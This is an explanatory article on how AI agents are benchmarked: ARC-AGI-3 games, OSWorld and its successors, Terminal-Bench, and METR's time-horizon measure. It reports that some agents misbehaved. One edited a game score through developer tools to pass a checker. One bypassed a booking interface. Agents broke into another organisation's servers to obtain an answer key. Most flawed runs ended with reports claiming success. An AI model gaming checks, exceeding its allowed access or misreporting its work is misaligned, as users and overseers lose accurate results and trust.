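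Early language models often failed in this way. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues described simple bandit problems in the prompt and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among the options. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each option's results that outside software had calculated. It did not explore reliably when the prompt contained the raw list of past choices instead. Those models are long out of date, but the way the history is presented to the model has also mattered in much harder tests.

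### Games without instructions

The best-known of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence. Unlike in a bandit problem, the player knows neither what the options are nor what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, gives the model's full instructions, which are five short sentences beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." So the model has a minimal goal, but it has to work out what winning consists of.

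Each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between its moves, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as green for "go", and used only ideas that almost everyone has, including solid objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things have goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make sure that luck alone would not get a player past the tutorial, the team ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps at a time.

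The score depends on the number of moves, which include both the moves spent finding out how the game works and those spent winning it. For a level that takes people h moves and the model a moves,

level score = (h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the software stops a model at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing under this rule, however long it takes.

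The foundation got its human figures by testing members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, though the design paper gives 486. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The figure h is now the median number of moves among the people who completed the level.

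When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% represents the pace of the people who succeeded, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 60% may therefore already do better than a typical person.

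### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50%. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at human speed earns about 4.8% for that game, so a model could score about 0.50% overall by doing this in one game out of ten. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A small neural network had won a preview contest with three hidden games in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58%. It learned which moves would change the picture, and it succeeded mostly by trying a great many moves.

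OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the problem to ARC Prize's scaffold, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and short notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the earlier history instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are general-purpose and open to all users, and if testers report them along with the cost.

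ARC Prize now publishes two scores, each from a different setup. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI did. The table combines ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra with the early December scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
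|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the software's role. The adapter accounts for 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's score, but GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar help in July and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. With the standard scaffold, which offers no such help, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months.

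ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept compact notes as it explored, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves remained. It wrote them in a shorthand it made up for the game. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. With the adapter, the model used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Constantin reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its launch metrics, so these details may have changed. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could win.

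Although the 99.9% run used moves efficiently, it cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while a person's attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

As in the earlier experiments, a computer helps by letting the model test its ideas exactly. In PRO-LONG, the memory system for long games, GPT-6 Astra could also run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built this kind of checking into a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write the rules of a game as a program and check them against past moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games with Schema.

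High scores on the public games are weak evidence of exploration, because developers can study those games in advance. Researchers at Duke University developed a scaffold on three of them. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but left it at 0% on a further public game. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping other games private and deliberately making them different from the public ones. A company could still train a model on thousands of its own games in the same style, which would leave the model less to discover. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. For example, Gemini 3 correctly used those tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code.

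### Choosing an activity and exploring well

Being able to choose activities without a task does not seem to make models able to work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. The models of 2025 easily filled ten cycles with activities they chose, yet newer models from the same four companies scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ARC Prize's software discarded the models' reasoning, while Szeider told each model in the prompt that its full message and thought history would be kept. But even with its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below the human baseline in July.

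A model that is good at exploring may not be inclined to explore. GPT-6 Astra investigates a game thoroughly when a prompt tells it to win, and the game has fixed rules and a definite end. Its score doesn't show how it would spend a week on a computer with no instructions.

A model can also be very active without learning anything, as Qwen3-4B's long, aimless runs in the sandbox showed. Szeider's agents had almost nothing to explore in the sense used for the slot machines. The o3 run on ant colonies drew on what the model had learned in training, and the model received no outside results that could contradict its expectations. The Gemini run in which the model predicted its own next action came closer to exploring, because the prediction could be wrong and the model found out that it was.

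## How do benchmarks score work done on a computer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has its own rule for winning, so the software can detect when a player has finished a level. Office tasks such as expense claims have no built-in rule like this, so people who build a benchmark for office work must decide what counts as done and supply a checker, which can be a program, a model or a person.

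### The parts of a task

The best-known benchmark for desktop work is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Its project page lists 369 tasks. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task has an instruction in ordinary language, a snapshot of a virtual machine with particular files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards and returns a score. The snapshot gives every agent the same starting point. The agent controls the screen until it finishes, something crashes or it reaches the step limit.

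*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its partners, follows this plan with much longer tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim. A guideline for filling in the form is already open when the run starts. The receipts are in an email account, the charges in an online bank account and the employee's personal details in an earlier report. The designers run their own copies of these websites, so the content is the same in every run. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts the designers supplied.

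The agent has up to 500 steps. It sees only screenshots, but it can open any program on the desktop, including a terminal. Of the actions the team classified, 27% were clicks and 25% were terminal commands. After the run, the checker compares the final state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The order of the checkpoints doesn't matter, so an agent can reach the same result in an unexpected way.

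### Scripts, models and people as checkers

A script costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It works well when a correct outcome leaves a definite trace, such as a record in a database, but it can't judge whether an email suits its reader or whether an edited photograph looks right. For those cases OSWorld 2.0 uses a model, which answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving a grade. The team tested each of the model's prompts on correct results and on wrong results that resembled them. The model's answers account for 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score on any one task.

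The score then depends partly on the choice of judge. The official runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both judge and simulated user. The OSWorld 2.0 runs in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-Plus for both roles and also as the agent. Scores from the two set-ups therefore reflect different judges and simulated users as well as different agents.

People can follow a whole run and see where it went wrong, but they are slow. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must complete each one before it can start the next. Annotators went through recorded runs and noted for every step which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

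The team then tested whether a model could take over this work, at a cost of about $250. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, while a second person working independently agreed in 95.6%. But the model was poor at recognising impossible subgoals, giving that verdict in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. For the benchmark's main score, people therefore decide which subgoals are possible, and the model decides which ones the agent completed.

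### All or nothing, or partial credit

The original OSWorld counts a task as either passed or failed. OSWorld 2.0 has two scores, as defined in a guide to the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The all-or-nothing score is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the fraction of checkpoints that pass in each task, averaged across tasks.

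The two scores can be far apart. At launch, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% all-or-nothing and 54.8% partial. A finished task contributes 100% to both, so the unfinished tasks must have averaged

(54.8 − 20.6)/(100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%.

If the model passed each checkpoint independently 54.8% of the time, it would pass all 27 in roughly one task in ten million. It actually did so in one task in five, which means its successes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks that it completed, while it missed much of the others.

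Partial credit can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0 (49.5% and 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the possible subgoals and Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6%, yet Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks. A user who wants a flight booked needs the all-or-nothing score, but developers learn more from partial credit because it separates an agent that fails at the first subgoal from one that fails at the ninth.

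### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

An agent system from Simular reached the human level of about 72% on the original OSWorld in December 2025, fourteen months after Claude's first score of 14.9%. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% and Opus 5 scored 83.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

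These numbers come from a repaired version of the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes an overhaul that fixed more than 300 problems in the tasks and their checkers. The scores are still an uncertain measure of how well a model uses a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors.

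The tasks are also short, taking a person a median of roughly two minutes, compared with 1.6 hours for the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The often-quoted figure of 318 tool calls per task is the average for Claude Opus 4.7 when limited to one call per step. The number depends on the model and how it is run, and GPT-5.5 averaged 150.

At launch, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The team attributes few of the failures to clicking or coding. Agents more often forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check the result. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of their activity.

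Two later reports give partial scores, which are comparable to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% in the benchmark paper. Comparing them with 20.6% would wrongly suggest an enormous improvement within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and its table lists Opus 4.8 at the same 54.8%. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) originally announced a "73% success rate" for Sai, an agent that combines several models, but Simular puts Sai's all-or-nothing score at 28.25%.

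Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, hosts the leaderboard with the newest results. Claude Opus 5 leads with 44.3% under all-or-nothing scoring and 77.7% with partial credit.

| System | Release | All-or-nothing | Partial | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 2.0 | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
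| Claude Opus 5 | probably 2.0 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 2.1 | 41.7% | 77.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

Part of the rise probably comes from changes to the benchmark. The leaderboard lists two results for Opus 5 at its highest setting, 13 points apart, without labeling the benchmark release for each. Simular identifies the higher partial score as an OSWorld 2.1 result. If the change of release explains the gap, revised tasks and checkers raised Opus 5's score by more than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the older release.

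The order at the top is also uncertain. The gap between Opus 5 and Sai is about three of the 108 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of such work, the 95% margin of error on a score of 44% is about nine points. Simular, which also helped develop the benchmark, measured Sai's score itself.

Scores for several newer models come from other versions of the test. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, lists partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks that Anthropic had modified, and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, on a subset of tasks that works offline. These scores cannot be compared directly with those in the table. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

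OSWorld-Pro shows that a good score on the original benchmark may not carry over to other desktop work. Opus 5 fell only from 83.4% on the original to 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, where Opus 4.8 led with 77.7%. MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2% to 28.9%, and scored just 10.1% on the tasks that used unfamiliar versions of Linux and its desktop. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers rarely train models on such systems. The scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, though, because OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer and involve more programs. Its main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every possible subgoal, with no partial credit.

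### Office files and the command line

The best models score close to the maximum on well-specified office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The model gets a short brief and works from screenshots alone, and a script then checks the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. They lost nearly all of their missing points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus scored 100% on the other 50.

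These scores include partial credit, so they should be compared with the 77.7% on OSWorld 2.0, not the 44.3%. The office tasks also have clearer instructions, and Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5. The word "solved" in the title therefore applies to editing documents from a clear brief, but not to work in which the agent must find out what the job requires.

The same models scored two to three points higher when they edited the spreadsheets directly with code instead of through the browser. Using code also cost less. An attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 with the browser, while an attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 with the browser.

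Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen, and the models seldom mentioned them. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation, so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for a checker. Trying again often didn't help. In four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

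Terminal-Bench tests how well agents complete tasks through the command line. Each task consists of an instruction, a container with the necessary files and software, a reference solution, a set of tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. By July 2026, top scores on version 2.1 were close to the maximum. OpenAI reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% for a setting in which four agents work in parallel. The benchmark's designers have since released harder versions. Snorkel AI's site lists top scores of 42.7% on version 3.0 (Claude Opus 5), 64.8% on version 4.0 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 71.2% on version 4.1 (an entry called Copilot Fusion). It lists both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% on version 4.1. The tasks differ between versions, so these scores don't form a single trend.

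Version 2.1 exists because version 2.0 had faults that a careful review before release had missed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of them, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests also required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instruction never mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken after release because outside software or websites changed, and eight had inadequate resources or other faults in the environment. (Some tasks had more than one problem.)

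The repairs mostly preserved the ranking of 19 agents, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose three places and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the tests are fair.

Time limits mattered as much as the faults. Timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, and extra time closed the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5. The higher-scoring scaffold mostly helped the model solve problems sooner, but the standard scores alone would suggest that it helped the model solve more of them. This is another reason to be careful with published differences between scaffolds.

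### Correct work that fails

A checker can reject work that a person would accept. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens by re-examining 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled all the runs the models disagreed on and a sample of those they agreed on.

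The recorded verdict was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these (10.7% of all runs), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. For example, one WebArena run was marked as a failure although the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

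The overall rate is a rough average over very different benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. The rate for OSWorld was 17.5%, even though Dong and colleagues took those runs from the repaired version. The rate was zero for WorkArena, which tests agents on business software and has checkers that inspect database records.

Checker errors lower a benchmark score more when more runs fail. In the audit, they affected 14% of the OSWorld failures. At that rate, a perfect checker would add about 2.4 points to a recorded score of 83% (17 × 0.14) and 8.4 points to a score of 40%.

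Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 8% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they make up 16% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 57% of the failures of an agent that scores 86%. The failures of top-scoring agents may therefore be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to the agents' limitations.

AI can speed up the search for broken tasks, but it can't yet replace human review. Buchanan and colleagues' automated procedure flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of 28 repaired tasks (57% precision). It missed the other eight (71% recall).

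### Bad work that passes

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often a checker accepts work it should reject. A checker can make this mistake in at least two ways.

A benchmark score can be inflated if the agent already has the answer or can look it up. Benchmark tasks and solutions are often public, so they can end up in a model's training data, and an agent with web access can find them during the run. Blocking internet access prevents the agent from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic for work that normally involves searching. Wang and colleagues cite a more extreme case, an OpenAI security incident in which agents broke into another organisation's servers to obtain an answer key.

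An agent can also take a shortcut that satisfies the checker but not the user. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only whether the route passes through the right places, a driving route would earn credit. The team looked for such gaps by hand, had coding agents try to exploit the checkers, and read the records of trial runs.

A benchmark's checker can have gaps that its designers missed. One task asks the agent to reach a target score in the small dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser. According to Simular, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped playing, opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent it to the server. The checker in use at the time accepted this. A later version gives zero to any run that opens those tools.

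Other cases are harder to classify. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 booked a hotel room in OSWorld 2.0 by reading the website's code and sending the reservation straight to its server. The user would get the room, but the pass is weak evidence that the model can operate a booking page. Steelman Labs sells a rival approach based on operating the screen, so its claim that agents bypassed most of the tasks needs independent confirmation. Benchmark designers could avoid much of the ambiguity by stating in the instructions which methods are allowed.

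### What a score leaves out

Success rates leave out cost. Opus 4.8's record run on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task, but only 20.6% of the tasks succeeded, so it cost about $350 per successful task. GPT-5.5 succeeded on fewer tasks but cost only about $196 per successful task. In October, Simular reported that Sai cost an average of $14.34 per task on OSWorld 2.1, or about $34 per successful task.

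The score also leaves out damage the agent does along the way. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as the user had asked, but published a secret access key with it. OSWorld 2.0 records such side effects in a separate safety report, so an agent can cause harm without losing points. Bin and colleagues find that tests of terminal agents also emphasize final outcomes, with much patchier information about how the agents reached them.

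A benchmark score records the outcome and not how the agent pursued it, which limits what the score can reveal about agency. Three agents got full marks in the dinosaur game. Sai wrote a program that watched the screen and jumped over obstacles, GPT-5.6 Sol typed a similar program into a terminal, and Opus 4.7 edited the score. Their identical results don't distinguish an agent that was trying to play well from one that was trying to make a certain number appear.

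A failure is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have lacked the ability or stopped trying. Goal-directedness, or how fully an agent uses the ability it has, is separate from the ability itself. OSWorld-Pro's step-by-step records give a little evidence of it by showing how long agents persist. On impossible subgoals, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. But Sonnet 5 may have continued longer because it pursued the goal more strongly or because it didn't notice that the goal was impossible. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions in a task where it went on to complete every subgoal.

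## How long a task can models finish without help?

Benchmark percentages depend on how hard the tasks are, so we can't tell from scores of 44% on OSWorld 2.0 and 66% on Terminal-Bench which kind of work models do better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced this measure for software work.

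### Timing people and testing models

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as spotting the shell script among four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are research problems in machine learning that take an expert about eight hours. In a nine-minute task, the model must find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files alone.

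METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, slightly less than the ordinary average of 2 hours 20 minutes.

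To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a separate set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each test task. Each run has token and time limits, and software scores the result. Reviewers then examine runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring software.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success on tasks that take people t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

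h₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the 80% horizon is (ln 4)/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, a factor of about five. Kwa and colleagues found roughly this ratio in their data. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon, a factor of about 200. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds.

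According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it to be the length of time a model can work by itself. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can also run all night without demonstrating a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

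A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed every time on some of those tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

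The human times come from people who were new to the material. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the employees who maintained it. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's two-hour task in about 7 to 24 minutes.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

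In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% horizon |
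|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks twice in 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the best models soon solved most of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model solves nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of the longest ones, so a few more or fewer successes can move it a long way. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that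 set of tasks.

In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold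 under the seven-month trend.

A working week is about 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting its older tasks. With longer tasks, METR can tell strong models apart again. But if it has to estimate how long such a task takes, any error in the estimate also makes the horizon wrong, so "about a week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal writes more cautiously that no model met the standard on work that relies heavily on judgement. Neither account shows how close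 the best designs came to being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to compute for a program that passes or fails its tests but hard for a research direction whose value may take years to become clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

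### How accurate are the human times?

Many of the task times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid timings. Measured times are less common among the long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, of which only five have measured times.

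The timings leave out failed attempts. For the 2025 paper, METR collected 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than 30 seconds, and 286 (51%) succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer to finish than those who succeeded, the timings make the tasks look shorter than they are.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these weaknesses in mind. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

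The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected for an error that affects all tasks equally. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose fast times would make long tasks look too short and understate the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

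Statistical choices also affect the estimates, and the effect grows as models approach the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

### Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time t makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which is the same for all 26 models and can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks with the same human time can differ in how hard they are for models.

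For tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, the average difficulty for the models hardly increased with task length. Outside this range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, roughly as METR assumes.

A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, because the tasks in between require only a little more ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth. Both versions of the curves did better than the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy.

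The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons among models of the GPT-4 era, but it doesn't undermine the figures for 2026 and has little effect on the general picture of progress. The re-analysis also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly.

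The relationship between human time and difficulty may have another flat or steep stretch beyond METR's original tasks, which end at about 30 hours. A 100-hour task may not be harder than a 50-hour one by the usual amount. If difficulty levels off there, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's test of video understanding, where the correlation between the two was low, and a 2026 study of economically relevant tasks that found much the same.

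*How to game the METR plot* (2025) makes a more radical criticism, that the method itself produces the trend. It argues that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the straight line on the chart. This is partly right, because the curve converts additional successes into multiples of human time, and METR tends to add models that it expects to set a new record. But the formula doesn't include release dates, so the line would bend if models stopped solving additional tasks or did so at half the pace. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

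The same critic also points out that developers try to improve their models at the kinds of task METR uses, a problem that better statistics can't fix. If companies concentrate on software because it is easy to score, horizons for software can grow faster than those for other work.

### A constant chance of failure

METR's logistic curve describes the data without explaining why success falls as tasks get longer. The constant failure rate that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* would explain it. Success then halves with every additional h₅₀ minutes of human time, as a radioactive substance decays:

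p(t) = 2^(−t/h₅₀).

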